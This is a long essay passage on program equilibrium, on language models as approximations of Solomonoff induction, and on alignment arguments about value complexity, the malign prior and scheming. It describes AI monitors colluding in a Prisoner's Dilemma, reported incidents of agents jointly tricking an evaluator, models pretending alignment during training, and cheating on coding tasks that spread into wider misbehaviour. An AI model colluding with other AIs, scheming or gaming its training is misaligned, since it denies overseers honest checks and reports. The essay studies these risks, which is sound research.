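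FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 points when defecting would earn 5. LaVictoire and colleagues think FairBot should defect in this case. Before it cooperates, their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. To prove this about FairBot, PrudentBot must show that FairBot's search for a proof fails. T can't show this, since an inconsistent T would prove everything, so PrudentBot uses stronger axioms here that include the statement that T is consistent.

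### Limited searches

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if those limits are unequal.

The outcome depends on which statement the programs try to prove. One program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, because Löb's theorem now supplies a proof of defection. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell asked in 2022 what happens when this program meets FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) answers the question for programs with equal search limits. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect"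 turns each program into the other. In the paper's proof system, it also turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

Other pairings are still unsettled. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is one particular program, which FairBot is not. It will cooperate with FairBot only because its search for that proof fails. To cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove within its length limit that a search of the same length fails, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. If none exists, FairBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

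A more practical objection is that people can rarely prove anything useful about the programs they care about, least of all neural networks. LaVictoire and colleagues acknowledged that their programs might need "intractably long computations" and that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

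### Simulation in place of proof

A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy whatever it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* covers a simple fix that Oesterheld published in 2019. With a small probability, say 1%, the program cooperates without running its opponent's code. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies the result.

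When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations is about 99 deep on average. The innermost simulation cooperates and every program further out copies it, so both players cooperate. If a program always defects, its opponent cooperates only 1% of the time, so it averages 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 points, compared with 3 for cooperating.

The method fails with three players if each program simulates both others. Every simulation then starts an average of 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 more, so their number grows exponentially. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solved this by passing the same list of random numbers to all the simulations, so they all stop at the same depth. Their best results assume the players share this list from the start. With private random numbers, a program's simulation of its opponent may not match what the opponent does.

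Oesterheld's program also cooperates with programs that always cooperate. He isn't sure this is a fault, because an opponent who knows the theory might submit such a program as part of a test. He agreed with Filan that the proof-based work is best understood as a metaphor for agents with good beliefs about each other.

### Language models that read code

Language models can make predictions about a program's behavior without proving anything. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% when they replaced every name with a meaningless string.

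They then had copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other over ten stages, each a ten-round game. The copies revised their programs between stages after seeing the opponent's previous code. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which needs only the opponent's past moves. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about FairBot's problem, in which two programs meet once and can use only each other's code.

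The researchers simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over. In a second game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, the plain score maximisers displaced both.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini write a program in response to the other player's code, test it, and improve it. The players quickly found the best joint outcome in three small games, but they always received equal payoffs, so neither had any reason to cheat. In a harder game where two players must collect food together, performance was unstable and fell in the later stages.

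Glass wrote nine strategies as short documents instead of code, and Claude Opus 4.6 decided for each of the 81 ordered pairs whether the first strategy would share a sum of money with the second or keep it all. The best strategy, which shares with exactly those strategies that would share with it, scored 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping the money scored 40.4. One other model made the same decision for 79 of the 81 pairs, and another did for 78.

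When the winning strategy meets itself, sharing and keeping are both consistent with its rule. Löb's theorem settles a case like this for FairBot, and a random stopping rule settles it for Oesterheld's program, but Claude simply chose sharing. Glass attributes this choice to the judge rather than to the strategy. A player who relied on this choice would be trusting the judge's habits without any guarantee.

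### Cooperation as a risk

LaVictoire and colleagues studied how programs could cooperate, and much of the later work does too. Critch, Dennis and Russell applied the theory to institutions, which can partly read one another through their laws and constitutions. Duclaux and colleagues use the same mathematics to study how to prevent cooperation. Many safety methods have one AI check or argue against another, and they fail if the two collude. If each AI would gain by reporting the other, collusion is mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper cites recent incidents in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some of them ended their own runs to get information for others.

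Duclaux and colleagues studied populations of eight simple programs, including FairBot with a limited search. When the programs could read each other's code in full, every simulated population ended up cooperating completely, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. FairBot made up at least a ninth of the mix in every fully cooperative equilibrium. When the programs had only partial information about each other, cooperation generally fell as the information became less precise. If both players can always change what they do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcome is mutual defection, as in the ordinary game. That suggests limiting what AI systems can learn about each other when one has to monitor the other.

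The team checked its theorems in the proof language Lean, and agents built on Claude wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. The theorems are about small programs that search for proofs, and language models choose their actions differently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) provides some direct evidence that information of this kind affects language models too. It found that signals of similarity can lead them to cooperate.

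## Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Solomonoff's theory describes an ideal predictor that no computer can run. Language models are neural networks trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. Hutter, Legg and some of their colleagues now argue that this training leads indirectly towards Solomonoff's predictor. The mathematics supports them in an ideal case, but researchers still dispute whether that case explains much about real models.

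### Prediction and compression

Good predictors are also good compressors, and the reverse is true as well. Suppose a model reads a text one symbol at a time and gives the next three symbols probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An efficient code uses −log₂(p) bits for a symbol of probability p, so the three symbols take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. A receiver who runs the same model gets the same probabilities and can decode the message. With a better model that gave each symbol a probability of 0.9, the three would take less than half a bit in total.

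Pretraining adjusts a network's parameters to reduce

loss = the sum of −log₂(probability given to the symbol that came next)

over an enormous amount of text. This sum is the length of the compressed text in bits, so pretraining amounts to a search for parameters that compress the training data well.

The parameters take up space too. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes, and a receiver who doesn't have them can't decode anything. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses a method that avoids sending them. The sender and the receiver start with the same short training program and the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the network's poor predictions, both of them train on that batch, and they repeat this with better predictions each time. The receiver ends up with all the text and the trained network. This gives an upper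 limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data:

K(data) ≤ length of the training program + total loss on each batch before training on it

A training program is tiny compared with the text of the internet, so a network that learns quickly gives a low limit.

### What the ideal case requires

After training, a network's parameters stay fixed, but its predictions still depend on what it has just read. Suppose the training sequences come in equal numbers from the three coins in Legg's example of Bayes' rule. After four heads in a row, the correct probability of another head is again 33/34, and any other forecast has a higher loss on average. A network with the lowest possible loss must therefore behave as if it applied Bayes' rule to the tosses it has read.

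Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, use this result to connect pretraining with Solomonoff's theory. If the sequences come from random programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of selection, then the predictor with the lowest loss is the one based on the universal prior. For pretraining to get there, three things would have to be true:

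- The training data contain the output of every program, in these proportions.
- The network can represent the resulting predictor.
- Training finds the right parameters.

A language model can't perform Solomonoff induction exactly, because the universal prior is uncomputable and a trained network is computable. Genewein and colleagues argue that a varied mixture of code, mathematics and literature can stand in for the output of random programs, and that larger networks reduce the remaining gap.

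Trained networks come very close to the ideal predictions in simple cases where researchers can calculate them. Networks trained on coin tosses matched the exact Bayesian forecasts and tracked the numbers of heads and tails in their internal states. In a harder test, each bit depended on a varying number of the bits before it. Networks trained on sequences of 256 bits again matched the exact solution. On sequences four times as long, an older type of network did somewhat worse, and transformers, the type used in language models, failed completely. This is a serious difference from Solomonoff's predictor, whose main guarantee is about its predictions as a sequence gets longer.

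Large language models also depart from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian can't expect in advance that new evidence will, on average, raise a forecast. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Falck and others that found systematic violations of a condition like this in leading models of the time. They reply that, in theory, a model is guaranteed to behave like a Bayesian only at the lowest possible loss, which real models don't reach.

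### Training on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to supply the right training data directly. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks on the output. To make this feasible, they limited the programs' length and running time and removed those that produced no output in time.

Most random programs print something dull, so the researchers drew programs from a simple statistical model instead of choosing every symbol with equal probability. This produced 137 times as many useful programs. They also proved that almost any way of choosing programs leads to a universal prior for some universal machine, as long as every program could be chosen. According to Genewein and colleagues, the training helped the networks compress data from unfamiliar tasks, such as reversing a string.

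*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) tested whether computer-generated data could help with real text. Bloem passed random characters through a neural network with random parameters, then passed some of the output through further random networks. The resulting strings had patterns, though they were made without any knowledge of language. Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million of these 512-character strings, then tested the transformers on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code.

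The transformers predicted all of these better than chance, without having seen any real text in training. They also did better than a statistical model that uses up to five preceding characters, which Bloem fitted to the same passages the transformers could see. Larger transformers did better than smaller ones. When Bloem then trained one of them on real data, it reached its best performance about a million examples sooner than a network trained from scratch, though that network eventually reached a similar level.

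But the statistical model did better on most of the artificial tests. One test repeated a simple pattern of six random bits followed by the same six in reverse order. Half the bits are completely predictable once the pattern is clear, but the transformers didn't master it. Bloem admits that calling the method universal is "a slight overstatement".

### How close do ordinary language models come?

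A model trained only on text should compress pictures poorly unless it has learned something more general than language. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. The paper reports that Chinchilla compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

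These figures leave out the size of the model. The test data was one gigabyte, so Chinchilla saved about half a gigabyte on the images but needed a 140-gigabyte decoder. Retraining the model at the receiving end wouldn't help, because the receiver would need all of Chinchilla's training text. In Solomonoff's terms, the experiment used a reference machine with a large library already built in. It shows that knowledge gained from text transfers to other data, but not that the model found short programs for the images.

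In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for models small enough to compress data well even when their parameters count toward the compressed size. They trained transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, and on combinations of these. Models with up to 20 million parameters could beat standard compressors by this measure on a gigabyte of new data, but only on kinds of data they had trained on. The transfer from text to images and sound has so far appeared only in models that are far too large to beat those compressors by this measure.

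In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) compared language models with Solomonoff induction more directly. They gave 26 models sequences of digits generated by programs from a class of 177,591 and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to the next digit. They then compared the results with those of a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far.

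A Bayesian mixture that gives a predictor weight w needs at most log₂(1/w) more bits than that predictor to encode a sequence, however long the sequence is. For a weight of 10%, the limit is 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, the best language model had used 4.5 bits more than the simple code, the median model 36.5 more, and the worst 128 more. A gap of 36.5 bits implies a weight of at most about one in 100 billion. Over 256 digits, the gap leveled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three best models, as it would for a mixture with a smaller weight, but it kept growing for others.

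That is good evidence against the idea that every language model roughly approximates Solomonoff's predictor. It is weaker evidence about the best models, because Solomonoff's theory doesn't fix the weight at 10%, and a different reference machine could make it much smaller. The models, which had between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters, also gave some probability to continuations that the programs never produce, which is unsurprising in systems trained on ordinary text. Zenil and colleagues, who favour a method that searches explicitly through small programs, make a partial exception for newer systems such as Fable and Astra, which they regard as combining language models with symbolic methods.

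Their theoretical argument is that the loss formula rewards a close match to the training data and contains no preference for short programs. This is correct, so any such preference must come from the data, the network's design or the training method. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), by Wan and Mei, had drawn the opposite conclusion by turning a language model into a family of programs that each unpack a compressed text. These programs are part of Solomonoff's sum, and they get shorter as the model's loss falls, so they account for more of the universal prior. Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but note that the other programs in the sum may together still contribute more. Wan and Mei later stated as an assumption that the sum over their programs is close to Solomonoff's full sum.

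### The case in *From AGI to ASI*

The most ambitious version of the argument is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), by 14 Google DeepMind researchers including Legg and Hutter. The paper is about how AI might develop after it reaches human level. The researchers call AIXI "our current best understood formal asymptotic limit of machine intelligence" and use it as an upper limit on what any later system could achieve.

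They argue that pretraining on very diverse data is a limited form of universal compression that improves with scale. Recent variants of AIXI, such as Kim and Lee's AIQI, rely mainly on prediction. Adding planning and search to an increasingly general predictor should therefore produce an increasingly general agent. If so, current AI methods might lead to superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier.

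*From AGI to ASI* describes these arguments as "neither complete nor conclusive". It lists continual learning, handling very long contexts and robust planning among the weaknesses of present models. It also concedes that modern AI is "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory", and compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. The comparison is a little generous, because engineers can calculate the thermodynamic limit on a particular engine's efficiency, while AIXI's score is uncomputable.

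AIXI's counterpart is a network together with its training method, not a finished language model, because AIXI starts with no experience and learns for as long as it runs. A specialised system can beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks, since AIXI is best only on the weighted average that Legg and Hutter use as their intelligence score.

### The time limit on each prediction

Solomonoff induction puts no limit on how long its programs run. A transformer passes each symbol through a fixed number of layers before it makes a prediction, so it cannot carry out some short programs. Hutter's code-breaking program is one of them, because its search takes far too many steps to fit into one prediction.

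Networks can sometimes learn shortcuts. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues review, Ruoss and others trained transformers on 10 million chess games, with positions scored by the chess program Stockfish. The networks learned to play strongly without searching through future moves. But even the largest, with 270 million parameters, didn't fully match Stockfish's evaluations. More data or a bigger network might close the gap, though Genewein and colleagues don't rule out that the transformer design is a limit.

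A language model can also get more computing time by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. This makes the objection less serious than it was for models that answered at once, but computing time and the length of text a model can read are still limited. It is more plausible that models approximate a time-limited version of Solomonoff's predictor, but his guarantee for every computable source doesn't apply to that version.

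### An approximation to what?

Sterkenburg thinks the claim that machine learning approximates Solomonoff induction has almost no content. For any predictor that a computer can run, even one that always answers 50%, one can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within some limit on program length and running time. By this standard, the useless predictor also approximates Solomonoff's, and the approximation would improve as the limits rose.

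The proof by Grau-Moya and colleagues allows the same freedom, since almost any choice of programs leads to a universal prior. They see this as an advantage because researchers can then favour programs with interesting output. But the theorem doesn't help anyone choose, because it covers good and bad choices equally. In 2011, Rathmanner and Hutter called the choice of machine a philosophical nuisance. *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, accepts that the choice may matter in practice and suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources.

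In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) gave networks random parameters and recorded which function each one computed. A function here assigns a yes or no to every combination of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs there are 2^128 such functions, so if all were equally likely, any particular one would almost certainly never appear. Instead, simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. A function's probability roughly followed 2^(−complexity), so one that took ten more bits to describe was about a thousand times rarer. This held for different ways of choosing the parameters.

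The result suggests why networks generalise well from data with simple patterns, and alignment researchers have made similar arguments about the goals a network might acquire. But Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with a compression method that looks for repeated patterns. Such a method gives the digits of π about the same complexity as random digits, although a short program can print them. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but sees no reason to treat this bias as a stand-in for a universal one, since every predictor favours whatever some compression method makes short.

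Sterkenburg also questions whether a preference for short programs explains the success of Solomonoff's predictor even in theory. To converge on the truth, the predictor only has to give every computable source some weight. The size of the weight determines how much error the predictor makes before it converges, which is what matters when data is limited. Sterkenburg therefore advises studying which assumptions a particular network makes and which data they suit.

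Saying that language models approximate Solomonoff induction explains nothing until "approximate" is defined. In the coin-toss experiments, researchers named a particular mixture and measured the distance from it, but nobody has done this for a large language model.

### When a small average error is not enough

Even a very close approximation can fail badly in unusual situations. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors whose expected code length is at most η bits longer than that of the ideal mixture. Suppose η is only 0.01, and some opening string of symbols has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. A predictor could follow the ideal everywhere else but give each symbol a 50% chance for the next 10,000 symbols after that opening. This costs at most one extra bit per symbol, so the average cost is at most

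10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits

The average barely changes, but anyone whose data begin with that opening gets 10,000 useless predictions.

Li and Teng proved that the worst-case penalty grows in proportion to η × 2^K(μ), where μ is the true source of the data and K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest description. The worst-case penalty therefore doubles with each extra bit. The average extra error, with sources weighted by their training proportions, is only about 0.7 × η. This would explain how a model can score very well on average and still do very badly on rare tasks. They suggest adding training data for rare tasks that matter.

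An agent's own choices can make this problem worse. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) considers an agent that uses a learned predictor to plan. If the predictor overestimates how well an action will turn out because the action is rare in its training data, the agent may choose the action because of that error. If the action appears once in 1,000 training runs but the agent always takes it, the possible penalty can be 1,000 times larger, on top of the penalty for a rare task. This matters for the proposal in *From AGI to ASI* to add planning to a general predictor. Suwandi notes that neither existing comparisons between transformers and Solomonoff induction nor a low loss on unrelated text establishes that any deployed model is as accurate as his theorems require.

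### Explanation and prediction

Most of these papers appeared after language models had succeeded. An explanation offered after the fact is weak evidence for the theory, especially if it could also have accounted for the success of a very different system. Predictions and methods derived from the theory in advance are better evidence.

The Hutter Prize, an early example, has rewarded people since 2006 for compressing a fixed file of Wikipedia text, on the premise that better compression requires more intelligence. This was a good choice of objective, because language models later acquired many of their abilities by learning to predict text. But the original file was only 100 megabytes and the prize counts the size of the decompression program, so the approach that later succeeded, training models with billions of parameters on far more text, could not have won.

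Bloem's experiment tested the more surprising prediction that training on data without any human content would help a network predict human text. It did, on a small scale. Other researchers had already found that images of fractals help train vision models, so the benefit may come from varied patterns, whether or not they approximate the universal prior.

The theory has also inspired new methods. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which names the Hutter Prize as its original inspiration, uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compression. It applies this method to a test of abstract reasoning without first training the network on a large body of data.

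## Can program length tell us what goals a machine will have?

Solomonoff's theory weighs predictions by program length, which alignment writers have also used to argue about the goals of people and machines. Some argue that human values are too complex to write down, and others that we can't infer those values from behaviour by preferring simple explanations. Christiano argued that Solomonoff's own predictor might contain minds with their own goals. A more pressing dispute for current AI is whether training favours models that only pretend to share people's goals. All these arguments depend on what counts as a short program, but nobody trains a neural network by searching for the shortest program that fits the data.

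### Are human values too complex to write down?

The complexity of value thesis holds that human values have a high Kolmogorov complexity. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, imagines an AI that has to be complete when its builders finish it and can't learn anything more from people afterwards. To act well, its goals would have to contain a large amount of information. The thesis assumes that a very capable AI could pursue almost any goal, since otherwise intelligence alone might lead it to good ones. It also has three premises of its own:

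1. Human values consist of many separate facts that no simple rule generates.
2. No clever principle compresses these facts into something short.
3. Leaving out a small part of them can destroy most of the value.

For the first premise, Arbital cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. The list doesn't reduce to happiness, even though a little more freedom often makes people happier. A powerful AI whose only goal was happiness would have more effective options than giving people freedom, such as filling the world with brains kept in a state of maximum pleasure.

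The argument for the second premise is that very few strings of 1,000 bytes compress to 990 bytes, let alone to 10. That is true of random strings, but evolution and culture didn't produce human values at random. Arbital concedes that a tiny program might find human values by rerunning evolutionary histories until a species like ours appeared. If so, the Kolmogorov complexity of those values is low, and the thesis, taken literally, is false. Arbital therefore restricts it to methods that developers could realistically and acceptably use. That rules out the tiny program, which would need far too much computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. A builder needs a description that somebody can find and run, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure the length of that description.

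The third premise, fragility, doesn't follow from complexity. A photograph contains far more information than a four-digit door code, but it is still recognizable without a few pixels, while one wrong digit makes the code useless. Arbital's example of fragility is a specification of a good life that has 950 of its 1,000 bytes in place but leaves out the conscious person who would live it, so it might produce none of the value. Fragility is plausible for an AI that pushes its goal to the limit, because such an AI will sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out, but it is less plausible for one that makes modest changes and accepts correction.

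The thesis is about goals that programmers write by hand, and it leaves open whether an AI could learn values from people. Language models have since learned a great deal about human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett asked whether people at MIRI, who had treated specifying these values as a major difficulty, should change their minds because of GPT-4. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and could state its judgements openly. Barnett claimed that developers now had something close to an explicit description of human values. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand them.

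Some defenders of MIRI replied that it had meant the values people would reach with more knowledge and much more reflection, not an average person's answers. The other main reply was that knowing values is different from having them. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but facts don't correct goals in the same way. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could still predict human moral judgements perfectly.

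Barnett seems right that language models make the original difficulty much smaller. Once a network contains a detailed model of human values, a goal can refer to that model instead of spelling the values out. But other short references also become available. Suppose "what people value" takes 20 bits to pick out inside the network, and "what the graders will score highly" takes 15. A prior based on length favours the second by 2^5, or 32 to 1, and examples that the graders score correctly don't change that ratio. The description of the values no longer has to be short, but training still has to select the right reference, and nobody knows how many bits either reference takes in a real network.

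### Can simplicity separate wishes from mistakes?

An AI could try to infer what people want from what they do, but people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer already knows the person's policy π, meaning what the person does in every situation, and looks for a pair with

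p(R) = π

Suppose that Anna watches another episode at midnight instead of going to sleep, and complains about it the next morning. Most people would say that she wants to sleep but has weak self-control. Other accounts predict the same choice:

| Account of Anna | How the planner chooses | Reward for watching | Reward for sleeping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect planner | Always takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
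| Reward minimiser | Always takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent planner | Ignores reward and follows a fixed list of actions | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary judgement | Takes the highest reward, but slips at midnight | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary judgement reversed | Takes the lowest reward, but slips at midnight | 0 | −1 |

The first three accounts are strange, but they are among the shortest possible. In any account that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so the account can't be much shorter than the policy itself. Each of these three needs only a few instructions beyond the policy. For the perfect planner, for example, the reward function is 1 for whatever Anna does and 0 for everything else. The ordinary account also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and how serious they are.

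Suppose Anna's policy takes a million bits to specify, the perfect-planner account adds 100, and the ordinary account adds 1,000. The universal prior then favours the perfect-planner account by a factor of 2^900. Watching Anna for longer wouldn't change this, because the observer already knows everything she would do. An assistant that accepted the perfect-planner account would conclude that she never makes mistakes and help her stay up.

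The last row of the table is a worse problem, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits to the program. Even an observer who had found the ordinary account couldn't use simplicity to distinguish it from its opposite, and an assistant that chose the opposite would try to keep Anna awake.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results for "reasonable" programming languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. In a contrived language, the ordinary account could be a single bit long. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the ordinary account is longer than the strange ones in a reasonable language. They support this by pointing out that human error is irregular. In one experiment, an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Cultures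 also disagree about which behaviour is reasonable. The result about reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, and including running time in the measure of simplicity wouldn't avoid that result, since changing two signs takes almost no time.

People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that don't come from observation alone. One such assumption may be that people who regret an action usually didn't want it. Human writing is full of judgements like this, so a language model can learn them, which probably makes the problem much easier in practice than in the theorem. But somebody still has to decide that Anna's complaints are evidence about her wishes, because her behaviour would look the same if she planned perfectly and enjoyed complaining.

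### Could the universal prior contain minds with their own goals?

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that somebody who relied on it for important decisions might receive predictions designed to manipulate them. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. The universal prior favours short programs, however long they take to run.
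2. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
3. Some of these beings want to influence other universes. They realise that their own universe is a short program, so its output affects the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior.
4. They work out which parts of their universe such a program would output, and make those parts spell out accurate predictions of somebody else's observations.
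5. When that person faces an important decision, they change the predictions to get the result they want.

Simulating another civilisation could be a short way to predict something, absurd as that seems, because a roundabout program can be the shortest one. Xu illustrates this with a made-up version of the Python programming language in which programmers have to type every letter ten times. Written directly, a program with 1,000 letters takes 10,000. But Python's exec command runs any quoted text as code, and quoted text is exempt from the rule. Typing exec takes 40 letters, and the original program fits inside the quotation marks, for a total of 1,040. For most programs, the shortest version in the awkward language is therefore one that switches to a better language.

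The beings might provide such a shortcut. An ordinary program that predicts a camera's images has to describe the laws of physics and then specify where the camera is in the universe. The beings would imitate only places where somebody is making an important decision. They can work out which places qualify by thinking, which adds nothing to the length of the program. The shortcut works only if this saves more bits than it takes to describe the beings' universe.

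Xu guesses that the beings could ignore all but one universe in a million to one in a billion, and all but one decision in a thousand. Together, these multiply their weight by 10^9 to 10^12, or about 30 to 40 bits. Xu also estimates that a universe with intelligent life might take only 16 bytes (128 bits) to describe, based on the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off. On these figures, the ordinary program still has an advantage of about 90 bits, so the beings would have to narrow down the possibilities much further. Xu thinks there is plenty of room for this, because a full description of the decision and its circumstances might take a million bytes. Nobody has calculated how much of that description the beings could work out for themselves.

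One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then switches to manipulation must be longer than one that stays honest. Xu replies that nobody has to write the switch into the program, because the beings themselves decide to switch. Another objection is that beings with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu thinks this might not happen, because a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that the simplest universe could dominate.

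The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a more basic difficulty in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Beings inside a computable program could influence the universal prior, but because it is uncomputable, they can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it, so they wouldn't understand it well enough to use that influence. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but they couldn't influence the substitute, because a practical method would favour fast programs and a program that simulates an entire universe is extremely slow. One reply was that an expert can guess how a government will weigh its advisers' opinions without building a copy of the government. This shows that rough understanding is sometimes enough, but not that it would be enough here.

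Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, was partly persuaded after earlier scepticism because Solomonoff's predictor isn't designed to expect that it is running on a computer inside the world. It may therefore give too little weight to the true explanation of its data, so the beings' explanation could compete. But the beings' universe would have to be simple, develop life fairly early, and have a great deal of spare computing power. Their hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guessed that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

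The literal argument has little to do with trained networks, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each prediction and so can't run a universe until life evolves. A weaker version of the worry doesn't depend on other universes. A learning method, like the awkward version of Python, might get its best results by finding a better reasoner inside itself, and that reasoner might have goals of its own.

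### Does training favour models that pretend?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility for trained networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), and Joe Carlsmith examined it at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer is a model that behaves well during training because doing so will help it achieve some other goal later. Carlsmith's counting argument is that a model needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward honestly, whereas a schemer can earn it with almost any long-term goal. On this argument, there are more kinds of schemer, so training should produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, which holds only that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. A related argument is that training favours simple models, and a schemer's goal can be very simple.

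Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Almost all the functions that fit the training examples give wrong answers to nearly everything else, so judging by the count, the network should fail on new problems, but it learned to add. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit the training data perfectly and do no better than chance on new data, so bad solutions exist, but ordinary training avoids them.

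This is a good objection to counting every function equally. Hubinger and others replied in the discussion that a proper count gives simpler functions more weight and correctly predicts that networks generalise. Program lengths show why. A table of arbitrary answers to all 100 million problems takes about 1.4 billion bits, but there are so many tables that together they could still have a substantial share of the prior. However, each training example eliminates all but one in 19,999 of them, so after 992 examples their combined share has shrunk by a factor of about 2^14,000. Even if the rule for addition took 500 bits, it would have far more weight than all the remaining tables combined.

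Training examples don't eliminate schemers. A capable schemer answers every example correctly whatever its goal, so only the weight each program starts with matters. Nobody has measured any of the relevant numbers, but suppose the intended goal and each rival goal take 30 bits, and a schemer needs 15 more for the habit of working out when to pretend. Each schemer then has 1/32,768 of the honest model's weight, so schemers are more likely overall if there are more than 32,768 suitable goals. If a capable model needs that kind of planning anyway, the extra length could fall to 5 bits, and 33 goals would be enough. If the network already contains a good model of human values, the honest goal could be much shorter, and schemers would be more likely only if there were far more suitable goals.

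Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model stores its goal separately from a general engine that could pursue any goal. They think training produces habits that depend on context, because a general engine would waste capacity on goals the network never needs. Even a system with an explicit goal may not pursue it in the way people fear. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. A stronger search would lead it to exploit the classifier's mistakes rather than blackmail anyone. For example, it might have the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

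From this, Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself in future AI is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their evidence supports far less confidence, because they show that one way of estimating the chance is bad, not that the chance is small. Their idea of separate habits also fits awkwardly with the Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which learning to cheat on coding tasks led to wider misbehaviour. But neither a count of possible goals nor their program lengths would have predicted that permission to cheat would remove most of that misbehaviour.

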